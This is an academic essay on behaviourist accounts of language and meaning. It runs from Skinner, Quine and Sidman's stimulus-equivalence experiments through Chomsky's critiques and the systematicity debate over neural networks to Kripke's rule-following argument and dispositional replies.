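Skinner used "rule-governed" for behaviour that is controlled by a stated rule. The step from "red" to "coloured" is rule-governed in a different sense, which is that a speaker can get it right or wrong. In Skinner's terms that step is usually contingency-shaped, because few people have ever heard anyone state a rule about it. He pointed out that people spoke for thousands of years before anyone wrote down a grammar. Their communities responded well to some sequences of words and badly to others, and later grammarians described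 regularities in those responses.

Skinner also treated a rule as just another object in the environment, and held that people follow one because following similar rules has been reinforced before. The rule is advice if the natural results of the act reinforce it, and a command if someone arranges a special reward or punishment. A behaviourist can therefore answer Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who wanted every principle of inference added as a premise. Speakers go from premises to a conclusion because of their history of reinforcement, so they do not need to state another principle first. This explains how people can take the step without an endless series of premises, but not why the step is valid.

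Skinner treats deduction similarly. Since people can write rules down and rearrange them, they can use some rules to produce others. Someone who has the sentences "Oak floats" and "This plank is oak" can write "This plank floats" and act on it without testing the plank. According to Skinner, people discover the second-order rules for doing this by finding that they produce useful results, or derive them by analysing the rules they already have.

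Skinner's view of meaning differs most from functional-role semantics when two people do the same thing for different reasons. The blacksmith pumps the bellows because of the effect on the fire, and the apprentice because of the verse. Skinner wrote that to give their behaviour different "meanings" is just to say that different variables control it. But a functional-role theorist will say that two people mean the same by "Copper conducts electricity" if they now draw the same conclusions from it and act on it in the same ways, even if one learned it from a book and the other by building circuits.

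### Quine's associations among sentences

Quine applied the idea of conditioning to whole theories. In an example from *Word and Object*, someone mixes the contents of two test tubes, sees a green tint and says "There was copper in it". The tint prompts the remark only because the speaker has learned some chemistry, which consists of sentences the speaker associates with one another. Quine acknowledged that people call some of these connections logical and others causal, but he traced both to conditioning in which one sentence is the stimulus and another the response.

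He compared the resulting structure to an arch. The blocks at its base touch the ground, just as "This is red" connects directly with what the speaker sees. The higher blocks touch only other blocks, but the ground still supports them through the rest of the arch. Similarly, no characteristic sight or sound prompts a sentence about neutrinos, but the sentence depends on observation through its links with other sentences. This account improves considerably on a theory that looks for a separate stimulus for every sentence, and it comes close to the functional-role theorist's picture of language as a system.

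Quine's associations and Skinner's intraverbals both have difficulty explaining the links that people constantly make without being taught. It is hard to see how a history of reinforcement could supply a response that has never occurred. Linguists pressed this objection against behaviourists in the years after Chomsky (1959) attacked Skinner's theory in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*.

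### Links that nobody taught

The best-known behaviourist explanation of these links began with an experiment that its designers expected to fail. The neurologist Norman Geschwind had suggested that people understand a printed word by way of its sound. If so, a learner who could connect a spoken word with both a picture and the printed word should also be able to connect the printed word with the picture. Murray Sidman, a psychologist with a laboratory in the neurology service of Massachusetts General Hospital, followed Geschwind's writings but thought this theory naive and set out to test it. He published the results in 1971, and *O primeiro experimento* (Sidman, 2009) reprints them with an account of the experiment.

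Sidman's participant was a 17-year-old boy with a severe intellectual disability who lived in an institution. He could choose the right picture when he heard a word, and he could name pictures aloud, but he could hardly read. Sidman used 20 three-letter English words, such as "bee", "car" and "zoo". The boy sat in front of nine small windows, one in the middle and eight around it. A picture or printed word appeared in the middle window, or a loudspeaker played a word, and he pressed one of the outer windows. The one correct choice earned him chimes, a sweet and a penny.

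The experimenters taught him only to choose a printed word when he heard it spoken. This took more than 15 hours over four weeks, and his score on the first set of trials rose from 20 to 80 per cent. They then asked him to match printed words with pictures, in both directions. He had done badly on these tests before the teaching, but now he repeatedly chose correctly, and he could also read the words aloud. He already knew 20 links between spoken words and pictures, and had learned 20 between spoken and printed words. From these he produced almost 40 new links between printed words and pictures.

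The journal *Science* rejected the paper. Its reviewer wanted a comparison with words that had not been part of the teaching, in case the boy had just become better at tasks of this kind. Sidman replied that the boy had only one chance at each new link, so he could not have learned the links gradually during the test. This is a good argument against gradual learning, but the experiment had only one participant. Sidman later said his team had been lucky, because some later participants needed several tests before the new links appeared.

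Sidman and Tailby (2006), in *Discriminacão condicional vs emparelhamento com o modelo*, the Portuguese edition of a paper from 1982, made the idea exact. A learner who chooses B when shown A has learned "if A, then B", but might not treat A and B as interchangeable. To find out, they borrowed three tests from the mathematical definition of an equivalence relation:

- *Reflexivity*: the learner matches each item with itself, without training on that item.
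- *Symmetry*: after learning A → B, the learner makes the link B → A without more training.
- *Transitivity*: after learning A → B and B → C, the learner makes the link A → C without more training.

Psychologists call items that pass these tests an *equivalence class*. Sidman and Tailby tested eight children aged five to seven, using Greek letters. Each of three classes contained a spoken letter name, A, and three printed letters, B, C and D. The groupings were arbitrary; a capital phi, for example, went with the name "lambda". The children learned A → B, A → C and D → C in each class, nine links in all. Before the tests, the experimenters gradually reduced the rewards until only one correct answer in five earned one. They then mixed in test questions, which never earned a reward.

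No one had taught the children to go from D to B, but they could have derived that link as follows.

- Reversing A → C gives C → A.
- C → A and A → B give C → B.
- D → C and C → B give D → B.

Six of the eight children made every kind of new link the experimenters tested. When matching spoken names with the D letters, five of the six made at most two mistakes in 30 trials. A child guessing among the three choices would have made about 20.

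Sidman and Tailby used this result to answer the linguists. They argued that the new links did have a history of reinforcement, because whatever affects one member of an equivalence class affects the others. Rewarding a few links therefore indirectly strengthens the rest. They also thought equivalence could provide a basis for reference. In their view, a child who points to a picture on seeing a word understands the word only if the two are equivalent, not merely associated.

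It is less clear what produces the classes. Children may give all the items in a class the same name and use it to connect them. Sidman and Tailby concluded that a shared name was neither necessary nor sufficient, but they based each half of that conclusion on one child. One boy matched the D letters well but hesitated every time he had to name one, as if he had never done so before. Another named nearly all the letters as expected but failed the matching tests. *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming* notes that Horne and Lowe later used Skinner's verbal classes to explain equivalence through naming. If they are right, equivalence depends on a verbal skill and cannot be the foundation of all such skills.

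### Counting the untaught links

The number of possible links rises quickly with the size of a class. In a class of *n* items, each item can lead to *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) links if we leave out matches of an item with itself. A teacher can join all the items with only *n* − 1 links. The number left over is

*n*(*n* − 1) − (*n* − 1) = (*n* − 1)².

| Items in the class | Links taught | Links that can emerge untaught |
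|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 7 | 49 |

Four taught links among five items can therefore yield 16 untaught ones. Sidman and Tailby had three classes of four, so the formula gives 27. They tested 18 of these as matching tasks. The other nine go from a printed letter to a spoken name. The matching procedure could not offer several spoken choices at once, so the experimenters asked the children to name the letters instead. Later experiments used larger classes, with six members in Sidman, Kirk and Willson-Morris's *Six-member stimulus classes generated by conditional-discrimination procedures* and eight in Saunders, Wachter and Spradlin's *Establishing auditory stimulus control over an eight-member equivalence class*. The formula gives the maximum number of links that can emerge, but the two children who failed show that teaching the first few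 does not guarantee the rest.

A method that helps students learn more than they are directly taught is useful to teachers. Matos, Avanzi and McIlvane (2006), in *Rudimentary Reading Repertoires via Stimulus Equivalence and Recombination of Minimal Verbal Units*, used it to teach reading to sixteen Brazilian children. There is less evidence from people with language impairments than the number of studies suggests. Of the studies that *Exploring the Potential of Matching‐to‐Sample‐Based Training Protocols to Enhance Language Abilities* reviews, only three tested symmetry and only three tested transitivity.

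Equivalence is also too symmetrical to be a good model of language. A speaker may infer "coloured" from "red" but not "red" from "coloured". Naming is one-way too, since "lambda" names a letter but the letter does not name "lambda". Equivalence fits synonyms and translations much better than it fits most of the inferences that make up a word's role.

### "More than", "opposite" and other relations

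Relational frame theory, which Steven Hayes and other behaviourists developed, extends the account to other kinds of relation. A child learns to pick the bigger of two balls, then the bigger of two boxes, and so on, until the words "bigger than" prompt the child to compare any two things in this way. The child can then apply the same pattern to relations that are not visible. For example, a child who hears that a small coin is worth more than a large one will choose the small coin. Relational frame theorists call this ability *arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, because the relation depends on a cue such as "worth more than" rather than on the things' physical properties.

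*Ensuring Effective Public Health Communication* lists several kinds of relation that the theory covers, including sameness, comparison, opposition, difference and hierarchy. Each allows different steps:

- If A is more than B and B is more than C, then A is more than C, and C is less than A.
- If A is the opposite of B and B is the opposite of C, then A is the same as C.
- If A is different from B and B is different from C, nothing follows about A and C.
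- If scarlet is a kind of red and red is a kind of colour, then scarlet is a kind of colour, but not the other way round.

The last pattern explains the one-way step from "red" to "coloured", which equivalence could not explain. The relations can also change how people feel and act, an effect that *Models of Cognition and Their Applications in Behavioral Economics* calls the transformation of stimulus function. For example, someone who hears that an unfamiliar drink tastes like the opposite of their favourite may refuse it without tasting it. With this addition, the theory covers much of what Sellars included in a functional role, including how words prompt other words and action.

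According to *Understanding and Remediating Social-Cognitive Dysfunctions in Patients with Serious Mental Illness*, several decades of research support the claim that people derive relations of this kind, and the skill spreads without direct training. Anyone who can follow a simple argument derives such relations, so it is hardly surprising that people do. The claim that they learn to do so from many examples is more distinctive, and it needs evidence about how the ability begins.

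### Evidence from other animals

Monkeys and pigeons can learn to choose B when they see A. If this training alone produced equivalence, they would pass the tests that children pass, but in experiments up to the mid-1990s they generally did not. Sidman and his colleagues tested rhesus monkeys and baboons for symmetry in 1982 and found none. The best-known exception is a sea lion that Ronald Schusterman and David Kastak trained in the early 1990s.

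These tests are easy to get wrong. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* describes the usual safeguard in testing for symmetry. After an animal has learned A → B, the experimenters occasionally show it B and offer A among the choices. They never reward the answer, because a reward would teach the reversed link. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* explains another precaution, needed for reflexivity. With only two shapes and two sides, there are four possible displays, and an animal could memorise the correct side for each. It would then appear to match like with like without grasping sameness, so the experimenters have to test it with shapes it has never seen.

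Relational frame theorists can attribute the animals' failures to a lack of practice. Parents constantly train children in both directions, by asking "Where's the ball?" and then holding up the ball and asking "What's this?" Few animals get such training. But a critic of behaviourism can instead say that the animals fail because they lack a human capacity for language or inference that conditioning does not create. The sea lion's success is evidence against critics who think that only language users can pass, but one animal cannot settle the matter. Researchers could run a better test by giving animals, or children too young to pass, many examples in both directions and then checking whether they could reverse links between entirely new items.

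### Inference under another name

A learner who learns that A goes with B and with C, and then matches B with C, seems to have made an inference. Writers in the field sometimes describe it that way. *Identity Matching and Stimulus Equivalence Learning Paradigms for Memory Rehabilitation* says such participants can "infer" the new match, and *A Functional Contextual Account of Background Knowledge in Categorization*, which credits relational frame theory with answering Chomsky, calls derived responding "somewhat similar to inference". A critic can therefore object that relational frame theory redescribes inference instead of explaining it. For example, saying that someone derived a relation of comparison may just be a longer way of saying they concluded that one thing was more than another.

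A behaviourist can reply that the theory makes predictions that the word "infer" does not. It predicts that learners with too few examples will fail, that further examples will help them even with new materials, and that changing the cue from "more than" to "opposite" will change the answers. The theory isn't an empty redescription, because a failure of any of these predictions would count against it. *Reconstructing RFT through the Lens of the Interbehavioral Field* also tries to explain the relational frame in simpler terms. The difference in size between two balls can control a response, and things that differ only by convention can later substitute for the balls. But its subtitle includes the question of what a relational frame is "anyway", and while the theory's central concept is still open to that question, the theory has not yet replaced the notion of inference.

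The reply does defend the theory as an account of learning. But a step that a child takes because of training can still be an inference, so the theory need not compete with functional-role semantics.

The behaviourist account competes with functional-role semantics only if it also claims to explain what makes a derived link correct, and Sidman and Tailby's experiment shows why that is difficult. They rewarded no answers to the test questions, so nothing in the test marked one answer as right. They acknowledged that they had simply designated as correct the answers they would expect from equivalence. The two children who failed chose other letters, and no consequence in the experiment marked those choices as wrong.

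## The argument from sentence structure

The children in Sidman and Tailby's experiment worked out new links among a dozen items. Speakers do something similar with sentences that are new to them, but word order affects which of these links hold. "Ann taught Bill" implies that someone taught Bill. It doesn't imply that someone taught Ann, but "Bill taught Ann", which contains the same words, does. Critics of behaviourism have argued since the 1950s that chains of stimulus and response cannot produce links that depend on word order.

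### Lashley on serial order

In 1951 the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley attacked the theory that a practised sequence of movements is a chain in which each movement is the stimulus for the next. One of his arguments, as *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* explains, was that when people type or play an instrument, one movement often follows another too quickly for feedback from the first to have triggered the second.

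Lashley also made an argument about words, using a sentence about a millwright on his right who thinks it right that some rite should symbolise everyone's right to write. The same sound occurs six times and a different word follows it each time, so the sound alone cannot determine what comes next. A behaviourist can answer the argument about speed by counting a practised phrase such as "good morning" as a single response, but this does not help with a sentence the speaker has never said before. Lashley concluded that the structure of a sentence is "a generalized pattern imposed on the specific acts as they occur".

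Animals can learn patterns of this sort too. In a task called a simultaneous chain, an animal sees several items at once and earns a reward only if it responds to all of them in a fixed order. Monkeys have learned lists of seven items, which can be arranged in 5,040 orders. They can also put two items from the middle of a list in the right order without going through the earlier ones. Reward can therefore teach an animal an order that is not a chain of triggers. Lashley's argument counts against the theory that the animal learns such a chain, but it does not show that reward cannot teach the order.

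### Chomsky's review and MacCorquodale's reply

In his 1959 review, Chomsky argued that Skinner's technical terms have a clear meaning only in experiments with rats and pigeons. If we take them literally, most of what Skinner said about speech is false, and if we take them loosely, they only restate everyday explanations in scientific-sounding words.

Chomsky first criticised Skinner's use of "stimulus". According to Skinner, someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. But the same person might have said "Tilted", "Hideous" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?", and Skinner could then have named some other property as the stimulus. If we can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, it does not help us predict what anyone will say. Skinner also held that a particular person or thing controls the use of its name, but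 Chomsky pointed out that he had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without having been stimulated by either.

Response strength is equally hard to apply to speech. In rats, Skinner measured it by how fast they kept pressing a lever after the food had stopped. For speech, he counted loudness, pitch, speed and repetition among the signs of strength. Chomsky replied that a visitor who wants to impress a painting's owner may do just as well by looking at the painting in silence and then murmuring "Beautiful" as by shrieking the word over and over.

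Chomsky thought the problem with "reinforcement" was more serious. Skinner wrote that readers centuries later can reinforce a writer, and that imagining things can be reinforcing. Chomsky objected that "X is reinforced by Y" then means little more than that X wants or likes Y. He also cited experiments in which animals learned without any obvious reward. For instance, rats that had explored a maze without food made far fewer errors once food was introduced than rats that had not explored it.

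The intraverbal, Skinner's counterpart to an inference, fails in a similar way. Practice may explain why a student answers "Paris" to "capital of France", but not how the student makes a sensible guess when first asked which city was the main target of a wartime bombing campaign.

Skinner did have an account of grammar. He suggested that a speaker first produces the main words, such as "boat" and "leak", and then arranges and qualifies them by means of further responses, which he called *autoclitics*. These include word order and words such as "not", "if" and "all". Chomsky answered with a pair of sentences:

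- "Struggling artists can be a nuisance"
- "Marking papers can be a nuisance"

Chomsky's examples "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "Marking papers can be a nuisance" have the same frame, but replacing "can be" requires "are" in the first and "is" in the second. They also support different inferences. The first says that artists may be a nuisance, while the second says that the marking may be, not the papers. A theory that describes a sentence as words in a frame misses the structure on which these inferences depend.

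The best-known reply came eleven years later from the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale (1970), in *On Chomsky's review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*. He agreed that Skinner's account of speech was a hypothesis Skinner had not yet tested, but thought it reasonable to extend principles that had worked in the laboratory. He also complained that Chomsky had aimed much of his evidence about learning at the theory that only the relief of a need, such as hunger, can reinforce behaviour. Skinner did not hold that theory, as Chomsky had acknowledged.

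MacCorquodale's main answer to the example of the painting was that a stimulus never produces a response by itself. Whether a visitor says "Dutch" or "Tilted" also depends on who is listening, what someone has just asked and what has earned approval before. This is a good answer to the charge that Skinner's account is empty, because an experimenter could straighten the picture and see whether people still call it tilted. But it helps less with grammar. Several causes acting together may explain why someone mentions marking papers, but not how a person who has never met the phrase "marking papers" knows that it takes "is".

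### Dependencies inside dependencies

Chomsky had already given a more formal argument in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). In English, "if" goes with a later "then", and "either" with a later "or". Speakers sometimes leave out "then", but suppose that they never do. A whole sentence can stand between the two words of a pair, and that sentence can contain another pair:

- Either *if the pump fails then the alarm rings* or the gauge is broken.
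- If *if the pump fails then the alarm rings* then the wiring is sound.

The same eight words appear in italics in both sentences. After them, the first sentence needs "or" and the second needs "then". A device that tracks only the last eight words has the same information at both points, so it cannot choose correctly in both cases.

Tracking nine words would solve the problem here, because the device could then use the opening word. But a speaker can replace "the pump fails" with "either the pump fails or the fuse blows", making the italicised part thirteen words long. For any number of words *k* that the device tracks, a speaker can keep nesting pairs until the inner sentence is at least *k* words long.

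A device can do better if it stores something other than the last few words. *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), which the psychologist George Miller wrote with Chomsky, gives an example. A coin is tossed repeatedly, with heads counted as +1 and tails as −1, and the average of each toss and the next is written down. The averages are +1, 0 or −1. A run of zeros that follows +1 is itself followed by +1 if its length is even and by −1 if its length is odd. A run can be longer than any *k*, so a device that tracks only the last *k* averages will sometimes fail. A device that tracks how the run began and whether the number of zeros so far is odd or even needs only four internal states.

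A device of that kind also fails when pairs are nested deeply enough. Suppose a sentence begins with *n* words, each of which is either "if" or "either". There are 2ⁿ possible beginnings, and each requires its own series of "then" and "or", in reverse order. The device must be in a different state after each beginning, so it needs at least 2ⁿ states, which is 8 for three words and 1,024 for ten. Any fixed number of states is therefore too small at some depth.

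People fail too, usually well before ten. Miller and Chomsky accepted that speakers have limited memories, and distinguished what people know from what they can do with it. Someone who knows how to multiply may lose track of a long multiplication in their head but can finish it with pencil and paper. A behaviourist who only wants to predict what people say can still propose a device with a large but finite memory. The formal argument therefore doesn't refute behaviourism by itself, but it does rule out the simplest version, in which a few preceding words determine the next one.

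### How much a child would have to learn

Miller and Chomsky also asked whether a child could learn enough separate links between words. They considered devices that choose each word with a probability that depends on the *k* words before it. When *k* is four, such a device produces text like "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms". A larger *k* makes the text more natural, but it also means more probabilities to learn.

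To find out how large *k* would have to be, they used an ordinary sentence. It begins "The people who called and wanted to rent your house" and goes on "when you go away next year are from California". The seventeenth word, "are", is plural because of the second word, "people", so *k* must be at least 15. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, the number of possible strings of 15 words is

1,000¹⁵ = 10⁴⁵.

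Since many of these strings never occur, Miller and Chomsky made a much more generous estimate. They supposed that a child learns sequences of grammatical categories instead of words, and that about four categories can follow at any point. That reduces the number to

4¹⁵ ≈ 10⁹.

They took childhood to last 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years. The child would then have to learn roughly ten values every second, and would need to hear each sequence several times to learn its value reliably.

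The calculation is a strong argument against a learner who acquires each value separately, but it does not apply to one who can use a single example to improve many predictions. A language model with a fixed limit on its input is, strictly speaking, a device that tracks the last *k* words or pieces of words, with a very large *k*. But it calculates the probabilities of all strings from the same weights instead of storing each one, so training on one sentence also changes its predictions about others. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes attention, the mechanism that makes this practical for long sentences. Through training, the network learns which earlier words to use when it processes the current one, so "are" can depend on "people" however many words separate them, as long as both fit within the limit.

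Behaviourists expected learners to generalise, and Skinner could have said that a child extends what it has learned from old sentences to similar new ones. Chomsky objected that nobody had explained what makes the sentences similar. New sentences need not look or sound much like familiar ones, so calling the child's ability "generalisation" did not explain it.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

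In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the structure of sentences and thoughts to argue against neural networks. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they called this feature of thought *systematicity*. In their view, this is because both thoughts have the same parts, arranged differently.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain the argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". A symbolic system might represent it as I(a, b, c), where I stands for introducing and a, b and c stand for Ann, Bill and Claire. The four symbols and the way of combining them that produce this formula also let the system write I(b, a, c). The system can use the same parts to make inferences. Replacing a with "someone" gives "Someone introduced Bill to Claire", and replacing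 b gives "Ann introduced someone to Claire". A network might instead represent the whole thought by a pattern of activity with no part for Ann or Bill, and it could then learn the first inference without being able to make the second.

In functional-role semantics, a word's role is its regular contribution to whole sentences. If a speaker's associations connect only whole sentences, it is hard to see how the word "Bill" can have a role. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed exceptions to this regularity, such as idioms.

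Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a network might behave systematically by implementing a grammar, as a brain presumably does, but that the grammar would then provide the explanation. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this by imagining a community whose language has exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Speakers could memorise these as a list and never make a mistake, but the list would not explain why everyone in the community has all four sentences, since it would be just as easy to memorise three. A grammar with two names, one relation and a rule for combining them would explain it.

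One weakness of the argument is that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. A symbolic system could have a rule that allows only *a* to come first. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a rule would be an extra complication that needs a special reason. That seems fair, but the explanation then depends on the simplicity of the rules as well as on the symbols. A network's designer can also build in a simple way of combining parts.

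Paul Smolensky showed how. In his scheme, one list of numbers represents each role, such as lover or loved, and another list represents each person who can fill it. The network combines each person with a role by an operation called a tensor product, written ⊗, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. It then adds the results:

- John loves Mary: John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved
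- Mary loves John: Mary ⊗ lover + John ⊗ loved

The two totals differ, although they come from the same parts, and if the lists for the two roles are suitably different, the network can recover who loves whom. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points out that critics still claim networks cannot combine representations, although Smolensky published his method in 1990. Smolensky agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that producing systematicity in a network takes considerable ingenuity. He designed this structure into his network, so we cannot tell from it whether a network could learn such a structure from examples.

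### Tests on trained networks

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) tested whether neural networks can use familiar words in new combinations. They trained networks to turn simple commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became two walking actions. When they divided the commands at random between training and testing, the networks got more than 99 per cent of the new ones right. In another test, the training commands included "jump" only by itself but used other verbs in many combinations. The best network then got just over 1 per cent of commands such as "jump twice" right. A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean would easily understand "jump twice".

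By 2021 researchers had tried similar tests on language models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. According to *Information Structure in Mappings*, these models did much better than standard networks but still made mistakes.

Lake and Baroni reported a more striking success in 2023, with a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a network on many small artificial languages, in which some made-up words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on them. For example, "dax" might mean a red disc and "dax blicket" three red discs. If "kiki" means a green disc, then "kiki blicket" should mean three green discs, even though the examples contain "kiki" only by itself. For each language, the network received the examples and the question in a single string and had to answer without any further change to its weights. It did about as well as people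 did on the same task.

Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined this method and found that its success was narrower than it seemed. The operations in training always produced between two and eight discs, so the network might learn to repeat a disc five times but never nine. It struggled with rules that differed even slightly from those in its training. It also answered unsystematically on many problems of the kind it had trained on, and it was sensitive to details that should not have mattered, such as which made-up word had which meaning. The languages in Lake and Baroni's main comparison with people all used the same three operations and differed only in their words and colours.

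These failures are good evidence against the claim that Lake and Baroni's method produces general systematicity. They are much weaker evidence about large language models, which train on far more varied material. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more favourable to networks, arguing that they combine familiar parts better when they are larger and have suitable practice. It also argues that human performance is an easier standard to meet than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. People often use shortcuts in these tasks, and networks trained by meta-learning reproduce the variety of their answers better than purely symbolic models do. But *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) concludes that networks still lack human systematicity.

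The two sides could agree about many of the results and still disagree about what they show. When a network makes the same mistakes as people, that is evidence that it answers as they do, but also evidence that it has not grasped a rule. Networks have progressed from almost complete failure on "jump twice" to answers comparable with people's, at least on problems close to their training.

### Success and explanation

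That progress refutes the claim that no system could learn such links from examples. Lake and Baroni trained their network on examples that followed rules, without programming the rules into it, and it learned to apply them to words it had been shown only on their own. The result does not show that children learn in the same way. The human participants had no special training in artificial languages, but they had used a natural language for most of their lives. The result also does not vindicate Skinner's explanation of grammar, which could be wrong even if learning from examples is sufficient.

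Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about explanation still holds. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) notes that their claim was about the representations inside a system, so correct answers alone cannot settle it. Budding illustrates why these representations matter with a network that correctly labels pictures of cats and dogs. The network might be using the shape of the ears or the shape of the pupils, and its answers so far fit both rules. Its answer to a picture of a floppy-eared animal with slit pupils will depend on which feature it uses.

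A behaviourist could reply that the answer to the new picture is also behaviour, so a complete list of the network's dispositions would include it, and no one would have to look inside the network to write the list. But like the memorised list of four sentences, this list would not explain why its answers, now to thousands of pictures, go together. To explain that, we need to know what the network does with ears and pupils. A behaviourist who claims only that training produces this internal structure can agree, but agreeing would be harder for Skinner, who wanted to explain speech without appealing to such a structure.

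The internal structure need not consist of written rules or the kind of symbols Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Budding adopts the philosopher Martin Davies's idea of *tacit knowledge*. A system with tacit knowledge of a rule contains no statement of the rule, but has an internal structure that the rule describes and that causes the system's behaviour. On this account, two networks that have always given the same answers may know different rules, and researchers would have to examine and alter their internal states to find out which rule each uses.

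## The argument from correct and incorrect use

Many philosophers think that a description of every answer a speaker has given or would give, and of the internal structure that produces those answers, would still leave out which answers are correct. Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument for this view in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using an example from arithmetic.

### Plus and quus

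Imagine a woman who has done many additions, but only with numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then asks what makes this the answer that fits what she has always meant by "+". Perhaps she meant a different function, *quus*, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes with the sign ⊕:

- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

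If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. All her earlier answers, such as 50 for 20 + 30, are correct whether she meant plus or quus. Verheggen points out in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the problem applies to every expression, not just to arithmetical signs.

The woman might reply that she once gave herself a rule, which was to put two heaps together and count the result. But she has counted only a limited number of heaps too. The sceptic can ask whether "count" meant counting, or a procedure that gives 5 whenever one of the original heaps has 57 things in it or more. Any rule she states will contain words that invite the same question. (Sellars used a similar regress against the idea that people learn a language by obeying stated rules.)

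Nobody doubts in practice that she meant addition. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, explains that the sceptic is asking whether any fact makes it true that she did, not how she could find out. The sceptic lets her consult every fact about her past behaviour, mind and body. If she still cannot point to one that makes "plus" right and "quus" wrong, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. Kripke did not endorse this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

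### What a speaker would say

The obvious reply is that her dispositions settle the matter, because even before anyone asked, she was disposed to answer 125 and not 5. A behaviourist such as Quine needs a reply of this kind, but Kripke had several objections to it.

One objection to explaining meaning by dispositions is that a speaker's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. Her dispositions therefore fit addition, but they also fit a function that differs from addition only for those numbers. Boghossian makes the same point about the word "horse", which applies to any horses there may be near Alpha Centauri, although no speaker could survive the journey to see them.

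Finiteness is the least troublesome of the objections. A defender can answer that a disposition describes what would happen if nothing interfered. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person would do with a brain large enough for such sums. But Fodor pointed out that scientists use the ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would be true if ideal gases existed. This kind of idealisation must have limits, since a tortoise is not faster than a hare merely because it would be if it were much bigger and quicker. Boghossian concludes that Kripke needed to show that idealising a speaker goes beyond those limits, but did not do so.

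Error is harder for the simple dispositional theory to explain. Neil, a character in Boghossian's article, uses "horse" to mean horse, but on a dark night he would also call certain cows "horse". If his word means whatever he is disposed to apply it to, it means "horse or cow", and he is right about the cow. More generally, any theory that equates the correct use of a word with how a speaker is disposed to use it rules out mistakes by definition. Similarly, someone who always forgets to carry will answer 115 to 68 + 57, and the theory implies that this person is correctly performing some other operation rather than adding badly.

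Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition concerns what the woman *will* answer, whereas the fact that she means addition concerns what she *should* answer. Boghossian quotes him as saying that the relation of meaning to future action "is normative, not descriptive". Kripke thought this objection would stand even if someone identified exactly those dispositions that lead to correct answers. Boghossian is less sure. He thinks those dispositions might also account for the "should" if they turned out to be the ones people have when their minds are working properly.

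### Whether meaning is normative

Kripke turned his point about "should" into a requirement that any theory of meaning must meet, as Wikforss (2001) describes it in *Semantic Normativity*. According to *Going on as one ought*, philosophers care about this requirement because it bears on whether meaning can be explained in terms of dispositions or other natural facts. But several philosophers, including Wikforss, doubt that meaning is normative in a way that creates a problem for such explanations.

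Everyone can agree that if "horse" means horse, it applies correctly to horses and incorrectly to cows. The claim that speakers *ought* to apply it only to horses goes further. A farmer who lies to a buyer by calling a cow a horse uses the word with its ordinary meaning, and his lie depends on that meaning. He does wrong by deceiving the buyer, not by misusing English. If someone threatened to kill him unless he lied, perhaps he ought to lie. So the "ought" may come from honesty, or from the speaker's wish to say what is true, rather than from the meaning of the word.

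This point weakens Kripke's requirement, but the simple dispositional theory still fails. Even if meaning involves no "ought", a theory of meaning has to explain why Neil's word is true of horses and false of cows, and the simple theory gives the wrong answer.

### Many patterns in the same behaviour

Brandom raises a related objection to regularists, who identify a word's role with the steps that people generally take. Suppose a speaker has called fifty things "red", of which forty-nine were red and one was an orange seen at dusk. This record breaks the pattern "says 'red' only of red things", but it fits the pattern "says 'red' of red things, and of oranges at dusk". Any finite record fits some pattern exactly, so the record alone cannot show that the speaker made a mistake.

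Philosophers call this the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a desired result. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) considers whether dispositions would help. Dispositions add what the speaker would say in other circumstances, but they do not specify when the speaker would be violating a norm. For example, a speaker may be disposed to call any orange "red" at dusk, but the disposition does not show whether this would be a mistake.

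### Ideal conditions

Most defenders of dispositional theories therefore hold that only some of a speaker's dispositions determine what a word means. They look for conditions in which the speaker cannot be mistaken, and identify the word's meaning with what the speaker would apply it to in those conditions. For Dretske, these are the conditions in which the speaker learned the word. Neil learned "horse" in daylight, so on this view his mistake on the dark night doesn't affect what he means. Others choose the conditions in which the mind works as evolution shaped it to work.

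Appealing to ideal conditions explains how a speaker can be disposed to make mistakes, but it requires describing those conditions without already using the idea of meaning. Boghossian argues that this is impossible. His example is a person who mistakes a currawong, an Australian bird, for a magpie. Good light would not prevent the mistake if the person believed that magpies look like that, that all the birds nearby are magpies, or even that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie.

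The ideal conditions must exclude every belief that could lead to such a mistake, and there seem to be endlessly many. To exclude them all, a theorist would have to say in non-semantic terms what it takes to have a belief with a particular content, which is what the dispositional theory was supposed to explain.

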